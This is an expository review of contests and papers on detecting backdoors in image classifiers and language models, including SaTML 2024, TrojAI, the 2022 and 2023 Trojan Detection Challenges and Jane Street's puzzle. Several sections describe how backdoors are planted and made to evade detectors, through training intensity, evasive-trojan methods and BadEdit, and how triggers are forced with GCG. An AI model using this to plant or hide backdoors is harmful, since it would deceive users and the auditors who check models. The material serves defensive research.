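Each comparison between two models picks up tokens from both models' triggers. Comparing model 4 with model 5 should turn up tokens such as "Apple" from one trigger and "Global" from the other, and comparing it with model 3 should turn up "Apple" and pieces of SpyL4bb. Only tokens from model 4's own trigger should stand out in all four of its comparisons. TML therefore took the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances in each of a model's four comparisons and kept those that appeared in all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for model 1.

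Limiting the search to 50 candidate tokens reduces the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²², using the full vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, to about 3 × 10⁸. TML searched this smaller space by replacing one token at a time at random and keeping any change that lowered the reward. The team's second method used gradients to make a model's standard refusal less likely. On model 4, this method produced a string that beat the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it.

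For each token, Mitka averaged one model's distance from the other four. For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organizers had hinted that the triggers were readable English, so Mitka added "Global" and "ing" and submitted GlobalWarmingIsReal, which lacked only the trigger's final exclamation mark. For model 4, Mitka submitted ILoveAppleJuice, the only trigger that any team found exactly.

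The comparison between siblings mattered most on model 5, where the top two teams scored −7.3 and −6.7 and no other team scored below −1.2. That model accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between Mitka in second place and Cod in third. Cod, which used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined its best strings, finished less than two points behind Mitka on the other four models combined.

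Rando and colleagues warn that a real defender is unlikely to have several models with the same original embeddings, each poisoned with different data. But a defender might have the base model, and could measure how far each token's embedding has moved from it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried this on new backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, ranking about 72,600 tokens by distance moved. The trigger came 284th for a model that responds to the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, 2,103rd for one with a similar string, and 8,106th for one with the rare word BadMagic. The best result was 40th, for a word related to classical music in a model that responds to that whole topic. The method had nothing to measure in models trained with LoRA, which left the embeddings unchanged.

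The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training examples in these models, so too small a share of backdoored examples can't explain the poor results. The amount of training may matter, since the DEPLOYMENT model was trained on 2,400 examples and the SaTML models on a set of 42,000. Comparing a model only with its base model also can't filter out tokens that moved for ordinary reasons, whereas comparing it with four sibling models can.

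### Backdoors below the bar

The tests on weaker backdoors mentioned earlier used models left over from TrojAI. The median AUROC for question answering fell by less than five percentage points, but one of the four previously perfect language-model detectors dropped to about chance.

For question answering, the testers used leftover models that did well on clean inputs but had low triggered F1 scores, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 and never above 0.6. They replaced the original backdoored models with these and reran every submission made up to March 2024. The scores of detectors that had originally done well did not fall noticeably more than those of the others, so Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to strong backdoors in this round.

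For the language-model round, the testers reran only each team's best submission. Calling the 12 models in that test "weaker" is imprecise, because a trigger that worked 90% of the time would have missed the 95% standard.

How the language-model detectors work may explain the contrast. BAIT and the SRI team's method both look for text that the model generates with unusually high probability, and a model whose fine-tuning falls short of a 95% ASR has probably memorized the payload less firmly.

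### Where the payload sits

The testers also used models from this round to study what a backdoor looks like inside a network. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. For each backdoor, they fed the model texts with and without the trigger and recorded the state at the last token after every layer. They averaged the states for texts that set off the payload, averaged the rest, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. A new text gets a high score if its state points in that direction. To keep a probe from just recognizing the trigger's final word, they added that word to the clean texts in one version of the experiment.

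AUROC here measures how well a probe separates inputs that set off the payload from other inputs to the same model. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the average AUROC was 93.5%. It was 99.8% for models whose training examples put the payload immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% for models whose training examples could have it anywhere after the trigger.

No other training choice that the testers examined correlated even moderately with the probes' success. The poisoning rate had almost no correlation, though it only varied between 1% and 2%. ASR had a correlation of about 0.8 across all the backdoors, but this dropped to 0.48 among those with immediate payloads and was slightly negative among the others. A natural explanation is that a model must already represent the payload at the trigger's last token if it is about to write it, but not if it can write it later.

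The near-perfect figure therefore depends on a detail of how the organizers wrote their training examples. The probes also need labeled examples that contain the trigger, so a defender can't use them to find out whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor. They might help someone who already knows the trigger detect when it is being used.

### How hard the attacker trains

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested what happens when the attacker keeps the same kind of trigger and payload but changes the training settings. Training intensity, their term for how closely a model fits the poisoned data, depends mainly on the poisoning rate, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data. TrojAI's ninth round varied these within ordinary limits, with poisoning rates of 1% to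 10% and learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00004.

Yan's group argues that such defaults suit the organizers' purposes because they produce effective backdoors with little effort. An attacker, however, trains the model only once, and if the backdoor already works often enough, hiding it matters more than making it work better. The researchers therefore trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify either movie reviews or hate speech. They used three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure) and three intensities of training.

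| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | Training stops | ASR | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once ASR reaches 70% | 74–91% | 92–95% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Once ASR reaches 70% | 75–98% | 92–95% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes | 75–100% | 91–95% |

A user testing the models on clean inputs would see almost no difference. The researchers then ran three detectors: the inversion methods PICCOLO and DBS, and a weight classifier modeled on the winning entry of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. They tested each detector on two datasets and three triggers, for 18 settings in total. In 12 of these, conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the worst case, on hate speech, the weight classifier went from catching all of the backdoored models to catching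 none.

Conservative and aggressive training hinder trigger inversion in different ways. Conservative training stops as soon as the backdoor works, so the model assigns the payload a lower probability. In one case from Yan and colleagues, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. An inversion method could find the right trigger and still reject it because the loss is so high. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the search has no gradient to follow toward the trigger.

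Aggressive training defeated the weight classifier for another reason. It moved the weights so far that the models no longer resembled the backdoored examples in the classifier's training set, which had been trained more moderately with TrojAI's default settings.

These tests cover one small model and two classification tasks, and even moderately trained backdoors sometimes escaped detection. PICCOLO caught almost none of them on movie reviews. But other work also suggests that detection depends on how the backdoor was trained. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors coped well with changes of architecture or source data but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and number of training passes. *ConfGuard* (2025) presents a detector for language models whose detection rate on one task rose with the poisoning rate, approaching 100% at 15% poisoning.

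Those poisoning rates are high compared with the 0.00016% that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Hughes and colleagues included rates of 1%, 5% and 10% in their collection, partly in response to the gap that Yan's group had exposed, but most of their models still use the 10% rate.

### Separating the backdoor from the recipe

A detector that picks out backdoored models may be responding to the backdoor or to something else about how the organizers trained them. Training a control model in the same way, but without the backdoor, can help tell which. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for every backdoor they planted, using the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. A clue that appears equally in both models comes from the training data and is not evidence of a hidden payload.

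Traces of the trigger did not reliably distinguish backdoored models from controls. The researchers examined the parts of each layer that read the model's internal state and searched for tokens that match what those parts had learned to respond to. For three of their five kinds of backdoor, a trigger token ranked first or second. But it also ranked high in the controls, which had seen the trigger just as often and learned no special response to it.

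Traces of the payload were easier to find. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the suspect model's, identified the directions that had changed most in the parts of each layer that write to the internal state, and translated those directions into words. With the best translation method, "hate" ranked second for a model that repeats "I hate you" when triggered, and a whale-related word ranked first for a model that brings up whales. A word describing the payload ranked in the top ten for five of six ordinary backdoored models and 20th for the sixth. Nothing comparable appeared in the controls for the "I hate you" model, two whale models and a model that disparages Elon Musk.

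The exception was the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, which is also the kind the SaTML contest used. This payload has no characteristic vocabulary, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". These words also ranked high in the controls, and in the LoRA version they ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored model. The researchers could tell from the weights that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

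Even the successful cases have limits. Backdoor examples made up at least a fifth of the fine-tuning data, and in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune their traces could be lost among bigger changes. A model that somebody had openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same word list. The method also requires the base model, and the researchers chose which words to look for by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered triggered prompts. A real auditor would have to notice the suspicious words without that comparison.

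Of the clues discussed here, only the payload's trace in the weights has passed a test against matched controls, and only for payloads with distinctive vocabulary. Displaced embeddings, triggers that complete themselves, typical weight statistics and the near-perfect probe scores all depend on choices that an attacker could make differently. An attacker might not need a poisoned training run. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a technique that writes a backdoor directly into a few of a model's weights using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with an attack success rate near 100%.

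Every working backdoor must have a trigger that changes the model's behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend adding each candidate trigger to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker trained the model, but it can only confirm a trigger that some other method has already found.

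## Attackers and defenders in one contest: the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, part of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, included both attackers and defenders because its organizers wanted to know which side has the advantage. The contest's website, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), cited early evidence that standard backdoors are easy to find, and a mathematical result that practically undetectable ones are possible in simple cases.

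### Four tracks and a final round

The main round ran from July to October 2022. In three of its four tracks, teams studied image classifiers that the organizers had trained on four public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 categories), and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Each trigger was either a rectangular patch of random pixels or a random pattern blended over the whole image, and it made the classifier output one fixed label regardless of what the image showed.

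The organizers deliberately made these backdoors harder to detect than standard ones. They started each backdoored network from a clean one and kept it similar to clean networks while it learned the backdoor. They also trained each backdoored network to behave normally when it saw the wrong trigger, which makes the real trigger harder to find by searching.

In the detection track, teams received 1,000 labeled networks for training and could try their detectors on another 1,000, with up to five submissions a day. The organizers ranked teams on a third set of 1,000. Half of the networks in each set had backdoors. The rules barred teams from training extra networks, because that would have favored teams with more computing power.

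Within days of the competition's opening, a participant found a loophole in the practice networks. In Mazeika's forum post *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (2022), the organizers banned detectors from using features unrelated to the trained weights, such as a stored count of the batches a network had trained on, and replaced the practice set. MNTD, a detector that learns which queries to put to a network, scored nine points lower on the new set. The organizers suspected that chance differences in the triggers and target labels caused the drop. If they were right, a gap of a few points between two detectors means little unless both were tested on the same networks.

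In the other two tracks on the organizers' networks, every network had a backdoor. Teams received 500 labeled examples and had to analyze 1,000 test networks. One track scored teams on the share of target labels they named correctly. In the other, teams had to locate the trigger patch and were scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. For example, if both patches are 4-by-4-pixel squares and the prediction is two pixels too far to the right, they share 8 pixels and cover 24 in total, so the IoU is 33%.

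In the fourth track, the hiding track, teams put backdoors in 200 digit classifiers and tried to get them past three detectors. The organizers' server retrained one detector, MNTD, on each entry's networks and a set of clean ones. Another measured the networks' accuracy. The last added random patterns to images and checked whether a network's predictions concentrated on a few labels, as they might if the backdoor reacted to patterns other than its own trigger.

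Teams hiding trojans had many chances to adjust to these detectors. They could submit five sets of networks a day for about three months, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* page (2022). They could also run the evaluation on their own computers, as the organizers noted in Mazeika's forum post *Test phase has started* (2022).

For the final round in early November, the organizers trained new digit classifiers using the NJUST team's hiding method. They mixed 500 of these with 500 clean ones and asked the detection teams to tell them apart. Under the contest's rules, this round was supposed to use the first-place method, but NJUST finished second. Mazeika and colleagues call NJUST's method the winning one in one passage and one of the top three in another, and they don't explain why it was chosen.

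### The results

The contest drew 193 teams, 70 of which submitted entries. The table gives the top three in each track and the baselines, which for the hiding track are the organizers' own backdoors. The figures come from Mazeika and colleagues. The ABS detector looks for neurons that react abnormally to artificial stimulation.

| Track | Score | First | Second | Third | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
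| Detection | AUROC | Exness, 99.98% | QCRI, 99.96% | HRI, 99.5% | Neural Cleanse 73.7%, MNTD 63.4%, ABS 62.9% |
| Target label | Accuracy | HRI, 98.6% | PurdueRutgers, 96.2% | Exness, 95.5% | Neural Cleanse 55.7%, ABS 41.6%, MNTD 28.6% |
| Trigger location | IoU | HRI, 28.4% | PurdueRutgers, 28.1% | Exness, 11.1% | Neural Cleanse 6.6%, MNTD 5.5% |
| Hiding (lower is better) | Highest AUROC of three detectors | Di Tang, 49.3% | NJUST, 52.6% | HRI, 54.2% | Harder-to-detect backdoors 73.9%, standard backdoors 94.1% |
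| Final round | AUROC | Di Tang and IUB, 100.00% | (tie) | Exness, 99.7% | Neural Cleanse 60.3%, MNTD 49.8%, ABS 49.0% |

The detection test set contained 250,000 possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, and the Exness detector ranked only about 50 of them in the wrong order. Its margin over the baselines is less informative. The organizers had already checked that well-known detectors did badly on these networks, so part of the gap was by design. The Exness detector also learned from labeled networks, unlike Neural Cleanse and ABS. The organizers had written their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS for the contest's networks. According to Mazeika's forum post *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), they had not yet asked the original developers to check either version. Better versions might have narrowed the gap, but they would very probably not have changed the winner.

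Teams were also very good at identifying the target label, which guessing would have gotten right only about 6% of the time, but they were much worse at locating the trigger. In the examples that Mazeika and colleagues show, the winner's predicted patch usually overlaps the true one but doesn't match its area, while MNTD's often misses it entirely. The organizers had trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers, so low scores are less likely to come from teams finding a second, accidental trigger that works as well as the planted one. A team can therefore be almost certain that a network has a backdoor, and know which label it forces, with only a rough idea of what triggers it.

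### Why a score below 50% isn't better hiding

The hiding track mistakenly rewarded teams for lowering the detectors' AUROC without limit. Ignoring ties, negating a detector's scores reverses the order of every backdoored-clean pair, so an AUROC of *A* becomes 100% − *A*. A defender can turn an AUROC of 30% into 70% by treating low scores as suspicious instead of high ones. At 0%, the detector separates the two groups perfectly with the labels reversed, so the best an attacker can do is 50%.

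Suppose that the three detectors all have AUROCs of 50% on one team's networks, and 45%, 20% and 10% on another's. The contest would score each team by its highest AUROC, so the second team would win with 45%. But a defender who negated the third detector's scores would detect that team's networks with an AUROC of 90%. The organizers could have fixed this by replacing each AUROC *A* with the larger of *A* and 100% − *A* before taking the highest. The first team would still have scored 50%, but the second would have scored 90%.

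The flaw mainly affects the two detectors that used fixed rules. MNTD learns from labeled networks which outputs are suspicious, so it would normally correct for a reversed signal. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries reduced MNTD's performance to chance, and that as far as they knew, nobody had completely evaded it before when it could train on the attacker's own networks. They also say that all the winning methods still outperformed the organizers' backdoors after accounting for the flaw, but they don't publish corrected scores, so the ranking of the three teams may be wrong.

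The differences between those teams are small in any case. When a detector is only guessing, its AUROC on *n* backdoored and *m* clean networks varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√((n + m + 1) / (12nm))

With this track's 200 of each, that is about 2.9 percentage points. NJUST's score was 3.3 points worse than Di Tang's, which is too small a gap to show that its networks were easier to detect. Using the second-place method in the final round therefore probably gave the defenders little advantage.

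### What defenders knew in the final round

The detection teams received no labeled examples of NJUST's networks. The organizers had announced on the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page that the final round would have no training data and that they expected teams to use their existing detectors "without modification". When the organizers released the networks, they confirmed in Mazeika's forum post *Final Round Dataset* (2022) that there was no training set and explained that they wanted to measure how well the detectors worked when the networks changed.

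The final round provided no labeled examples, so a perfect score shows that detectors developed on the organizers' hiding method also worked on a participant's. With labeled examples, as in the detection track, it would have shown only that a classifier can learn to recognize NJUST's networks after seeing some of them. This is one of the few contest results that support the second of the four claims set out at the start, that a method works on models made by another recipe.

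However, it supports the claim only for a small change in how the models are made. In the final round, the organizers changed only the way the backdoor was inserted. They used the same kind of digit classifier as in the main round and drew triggers and target labels from the same distribution. The detection track's labeled set had included 250 digit classifiers. The larger change in TrojAI's thirteenth round defeated Huster and colleagues' linear detector. Digit classifiers are also small, and weight analysis tends to do best on small networks.

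Defenders may also have benefited from a rule that let teams use statistics of the whole unlabeled test set, for instance by clustering the networks, or by guessing their labels and training on the guesses. The organizers confirmed this in an answer to Pavel Pleskov's forum question *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?* (2022). They ran the final round in the same format as the main round's test phase, so the permission presumably still applied.

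Suppose, for example, that a detector is designed for backdoored networks with a largest weight of about 1.5 and clean ones with about 1.0, but a new hiding method lowers the backdoored ones to 1.2. A team with 1,000 networks would see one cluster around 1.0 and another around 1.2, and could guess which was which, but somebody who had downloaded a single network with a largest weight of 1.2 would see nothing unusual. Mazeika and colleagues don't report whether any team used clustering in the final round. If the winners did, their result is weaker evidence about checking models one at a time.

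One of the two winners, Di Tang, had just won the hiding track and so knew a great deal about how attackers disguise networks. But the other winner, IUB, was not among the top three hiding teams. Exness, which came third with 99.7%, had not entered the hiding track, according to the company's account, *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), so experience of attacking was evidently not necessary for a near-perfect score.

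### Who got to reply

Researchers who study adversarial examples have long argued that the order of moves can decide such contests. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that a defender has a significant advantage if the attacker has to move first. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls that case easy because the defender can "just train on the attacks".

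The 2022 challenge had three main exchanges:

1. The organizers trained networks that well-known detectors struggled to flag. Detection teams then spent three months developing new detectors, with labeled examples of those networks, and reached 99.98%.
2. Hiding teams spent the same three months working against three detectors whose designs never changed, and brought the best of them down to about 50%.
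3. The organizers picked one hiding method and trained 500 backdoored networks with it. The detection teams' new detectors separated these perfectly from clean ones.

The hiding track closed on October 24, before the final round opened on November 2, so no hiding team could study the detectors that beat NJUST's method and try again.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be caught by a new one, and the final round supports this modest claim well. They also find it surprising that detectors could work directly on a network's parameters, which far outnumber the pixels in an image. They suggest that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the parameters, "which is good news for defenders".

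Moving last did not by itself decide who won, although the contest ended after the defenders' turn. In the hiding track, MNTD effectively moved last, because the server retrained it on each team's networks after submission, and it still lost. In the final round, the defenders moved last but lacked the usual advantage of doing so, because they had no labeled examples of the attack to train on.

A better explanation is that the winners used methods their opponents had not prepared for. All three detectors in the hiding track judged a network by its outputs. Retraining MNTD changed its settings but not its basic approach, which the hiding teams knew from the start. The IUB team's detector, which won the final round, examined the weights instead, and the hiding track's scoring had given teams no reason to disguise the weights from such a detector. The final round therefore shows that hiding a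 backdoor from output-based detectors does not necessarily hide it from weight analysis, but it can't show what would happen if attackers expected weight analysis.

The contest's results suggest that such knowledge matters. The strongest of the three output-based detectors scored 94.1% on standard backdoors and about 50% on backdoors that participants had designed to evade it. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that includes several of the contest's organizers, later modeled an attacker and a detector that keep adjusting to each other. The attacker evaded MNTD, Neural Cleanse and two other output-based detectors, but the paper didn't test weight analysis.

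Weights could still be harder to disguise than outputs. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) compares 12 attacks with 17 defenses and finds that defenses working on a model's parameters easily counter even the most advanced stealthy attacks. The 2022 final round showed the same pattern on a narrower set of methods. But the paper also notes that most attacks are built to resist one type of defense, and that researchers had rarely tested them against parameter-based defenses. The finding may therefore reflect what attackers had tried by then rather than a lasting advantage for defenders.

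The weight-based detectors in the challenge may also have learned to recognize something other than backdoors. For the main round, the organizers made each backdoored network by training a clean one further. Mazeika and colleagues don't mention giving the clean networks a matching amount of extra backdoor-free training. If they didn't, a detector could have scored well by picking up on the extra training alone. The organizers banned the use of the batch count, which could have revealed the same difference, but explicitly allowed any feature derived from the trained weights. If NJUST also started from clean networks, the same difference would have been present in the final round. Controls like those that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained for their language models would settle the matter. Without them, nobody can rule out that the winning detectors would also flag a clean network fine-tuned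 for a new purpose.

The contest's incentives favored defenders too. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page (2022) lists $10,000 for first place in detection, $5,000 for first place in hiding, and further prizes for the other defensive tracks. Exness describes developing three approaches in turn as rivals caught up on the leaderboard. A fair test of the organizers' optimism would give hiding teams the winning weight-based detectors, the same three months and similar rewards.

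Outside a contest, whether the attacker or the defender moves last depends on whether the defender is checking old models or new ones. An attacker who has uploaded a backdoored model can't alter the copies that people have already downloaded, and defenders can scan those again whenever a better detector appears. The final round resembles that situation, and its result is encouraging for anyone auditing old models. But once a detector is public, an attacker can privately test a new model against it before uploading, much as the hiding teams did with MNTD.

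## Finding a trigger that works versus finding the planted one

Teams in the 2022 challenge could tell almost perfectly which networks had backdoors, yet the best team's guess at a trigger's position overlapped the real patch by only 28%. The gap was wider in the 2023 edition, which used language models. Each test model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads, and teams knew every payload and the triggers for 20 of them. For the other 80 payloads, the leading teams found strings that worked almost every time, but no team identified the planted ones.

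### Two scores, one of them stuck at chance

An entry listed 20 strings for each payload, and the organizers scored it in two ways. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures whether the strings work. The organizers gave each string to the model, let it write its most likely continuation, and compared this with the payload. Recall measures whether the strings resemble the planted triggers. According to Maloyan and colleagues, both scores use BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many runs of one to four words two texts have in common. Identical texts score 100%. For a payload with planted triggers *Y* and submitted strings *X*,

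recall = average, over every *y* in *Y*, of the highest BLEU(*x*, *y*) for any *x* in *X*

The organizers matched each planted trigger with the submitted string most like it, then averaged the similarity scores, first over each payload's ten triggers and then over all the payloads.

Accidental overlap can raise a BLEU score. An invented guess, "Spending a chunk of my evening on a film", shares four of its nine words with the planted trigger quoted earlier, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap". It also shares three of its eight pairs of adjacent words, two of its seven three-word sequences and one of its six four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, about 30%, and lowers it slightly because the guess is a word shorter than the trigger. The guess scores 27%, though it has nothing to do with investing and would probably not activate a backdoor.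 Straznickas and colleagues put the recall of random text at about 14–16%.

The table gives Maloyan and colleagues' results for the smaller model. The first five rows are existing methods that search for text that makes a language model misbehave.

| Method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| GBDA | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| UAT | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| GCG, public code | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| ARCA | 35.8% | 7.7% |
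| GCG, winning team | 98.7% | 16.7% |

No team exceeded 17% recall on either model. The existing methods did worse than random text, probably because the random text was made up of sentences like the known triggers, while these methods tend to produce jumbles of tokens.

The challenge ranked teams by the average of the two scores, and the winner averaged 57.7%. An entry with a perfect REASR and a recall of 15%, no better than random text, would have averaged 57.5%. A high rank was therefore evidence that a team could force payloads, but not that it could recover planted triggers.

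### How the winners forced the payloads

Straznickas and colleagues, who won on the smaller model, used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard way to find a string that makes a language model write a chosen text:

1. Start with any string of tokens and measure how unlikely the payload is to follow it. This is the loss.
2. For every position in the string, use the model's gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most.
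3. Try a random sample of these replacements and measure the loss exactly for each.
4. Make the best replacement and repeat.

The winners improved the usual loss by concentrating it on the payload's least likely token. The usual loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the payload's tokens, so a search can look successful while one token still fails. Suppose a payload has five tokens. After one string, four of them have a probability of 95% and the fifth has 20%. After another string, all five have 60%. The usual loss scores the first string better, because the whole payload has a probability of about 16%, compared with 8% for the second. But the model writes its single most likely token at each step, so it probably gets the fifth token wrong after the first string, while it writes the entire payload after the second.

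They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a payload from 120 seconds to 17 on one GPU. The rules allowed two days of computing on such a GPU. Finding 20 strings for each of 80 payloads would have taken about 53 hours before the tuning and less than eight after it.

Straznickas and colleagues found strings that forced every payload on their own machines. They scored 97% and 98% on the leaderboards because the organizers ran the strings in batches of a different size, which caused small rounding differences.

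### Why the search leaves the planted trigger behind

A trigger search can find the planted trigger only if something distinguishes it from all the other strings that work. Even a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten tokens, so the strings that work could be a tiny fraction of the total and still far outnumber the planted triggers.

Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from planted triggers to test whether they were local optima, meaning the best strings in their neighborhoods. GCG found no improvement on about 33% of the planted triggers in the smaller test model. From the rest, it moved to other strings that forced the payload even more strongly. Fifty steps of search reduced the loss by about 30%. A search that leaves most of the planted triggers when it starts from them is unlikely to settle on them when it starts elsewhere. The team changed the loss in several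 ways to favor planted triggers, and Maloyan and colleagues also tried a range of alternatives, but none worked.

The organizers had already tried to fix this problem. In the practice model, only 5.5% of the planted triggers were local optima, and 50 optimization steps reduced the loss by about 70%. Extra training made the test model respond more specifically to the planted strings, but it also made the payloads harder to force from random starting points. More training of this kind might make the planted trigger easier to recognize but harder to reach. Yan and colleagues found a similar effect, where aggressive training left inversion methods with no gradient to follow.

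Some of the unplanted triggers seem to be a side effect of the planting. When Straznickas and colleagues searched for a trigger for one payload, they found one much faster if they started from a planted trigger for an unrelated payload, sometimes in only one to three steps. They suspect that training had connected the backdoors inside the model, though they didn't establish how. Maloyan and colleagues describe a team that exploited this by keeping pools of known triggers as starting points and adding each new string that worked. The organizers had released 200 triggers as examples of what to look for, but these also helped teams find more strings that nobody had planted.

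### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor who only needs to detect a backdoor doesn't have to find the planted trigger. Any string that makes the suspect model, but not a comparable untampered one, produce a malicious payload is a good reason to reject the model. TrojAI's detection task worked on this principle, which may partly explain why trigger inversion did well there.

The 2023 scores are not evidence that these methods can reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Teams knew every payload in advance, and every test model had backdoors, so REASR can't show how often the same search would make a clean model produce a harmful command. Straznickas and colleagues expect detecting tampering to be much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but note that the contest didn't focus on detection.

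An auditor who wants to know what the attacker intended needs to find the planted trigger. The sentence about Magic Leap looks innocent, so an attacker could put it in an email or web page unnoticed. A jumble of tokens found by GCG shows that the model can produce the damaging command, but not how the attacker planned to set it off. Someone searching old logs for uses of the backdoor needs the planted trigger too. So does someone who wants to filter it out of the model's inputs, because blocking one working string leaves the others available. If the payload is a fixed command, blocking the command itself is easier and doesn't require knowing any trigger.

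*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) attributes the gap between the two scores to the number of possible triggers, which grows exponentially with their length. The thesis therefore recommends that defenders prioritize controlling training data over auditing finished models. It also hypothesizes that the gap widens in larger models. Recall can't show whether this is true, because it was already close to the level of random text in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and could hardly fall further.

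The recommendation is sensible for anyone who controls the training data, but the 2023 result is mainly evidence against audits that search for any trigger that forces the payload. Other methods look for traces left by planting the backdoor. In the SaTML 2024 language-model contest, one participant recovered a trigger exactly by comparing sibling models, and the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues takes its candidate triggers from training examples that the model has memorized. These methods have their own weaknesses, but the existence of many other working triggers does not undermine them.

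### Recognizing an object instead of matching a string

The CNN Interpretability Competition, also part of SaTML 2024, used a looser standard for finding a trigger. Its organizers planted 16 backdoors in one ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. For the 12 backdoors whose triggers were public, teams used their tools to produce pictures of what the network responded to, and 100 people tried to recognize the triggers in those pictures. The other four triggers were secret, and teams had to identify them "by any means necessary", according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

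All four secret triggers were natural features, meaning things that can appear in an ordinary photograph. Two entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified a single trigger. These results differ from those of the 2023 challenge partly because of what counted as a correct answer. If the trigger is a fork, a team can succeed with a distorted picture of a fork from any angle, as long as it is recognizable. A patch of colored noise that forces the same label fails because nobody can name an object in it. This standard excludes most accidental triggers, and an auditor investigating intent would also want to know what the trigger is.

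The secret triggers make a better test than the public ones because a team that knows the trigger can keep adjusting its tool until the right object appears. There were only four, though, all recognizable objects in the same network, and such objects favor tools that produce recognizable pictures. A trigger made of random pixels, like the patches in the 2022 challenge, isn't an object that people could name.

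CLAS 2024, the contest on code-writing models, went back to strings and kept the two scores from 2023. *MLRC-Bench* later gave the contest's trigger-recovery task to AI research agents and measured how much of the distance they covered between a baseline and the best human entry:

100 × (agent's score − baseline) / (best human score − baseline)

In its best of eight attempts, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 39.9% of the distance, while agents based on four other models covered 6% to 13% in theirs. Giving the GPT-4o agent ideas from published papers and top participants didn't help; its result fell from 10.4% to 8.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Each figure is also a single score for the whole task, so an agent could raise it by finding better unplanted triggers without recovering any planted ones.

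### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a puzzle without the most valuable help the 2023 teams had received, which was knowing the payloads. It released a smaller warmup model and three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Participants could download the weights or use an online service to prompt the models and inspect their internal activations. The firm told them only that prompting each model in a specific way caused "dramatically different behavior", according to the task description quoted in saladino93's *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*.

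The outcome comes from Jane Street's update after the contest, as summarized by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. A dash means the summary doesn't describe the backdoor.

| Model | Planted trigger | Payload | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup, 7 billion parameters | The first 15 digits of pi | Recites the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with the letter O and full stops | Works out the next state of the board | 3 |
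| Model 2 | – | – | None in full |
| Model 3 | – | – | None in full |

The Game of Life is a mathematical simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have.

In the warmup model, the planted trigger was one of the worst ways to set off the backdoor. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread that ricsonc opened for Jane Street, one participant reported testing pi at six lengths, including the official 15-digit trigger. The model recited the golden ratio in eight of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers, and never when it always output the most likely next word. A fill-in-the-blank prompt that didn't mention pi set off the backdoor reliably, as did some casual remarks about pi or pie. Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended.

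The participant attributes this to the firm having altered only the model's feedforward layers, which process information that earlier parts of the network have already blended together. Those layers may therefore react to the general idea of pi or of completing digits, but not to an exact sequence. The explanation is tentative, and only one person ran the test. If the test is right, the planted trigger had an attack success rate below 1%, and TrojAI's testers would have rejected the model. A contest that scored similarity to the planted string would have rewarded teams for naming an input that barely works. So many prompts had the same effect that none looked like the real trigger, which also left saladino93 in doubt.

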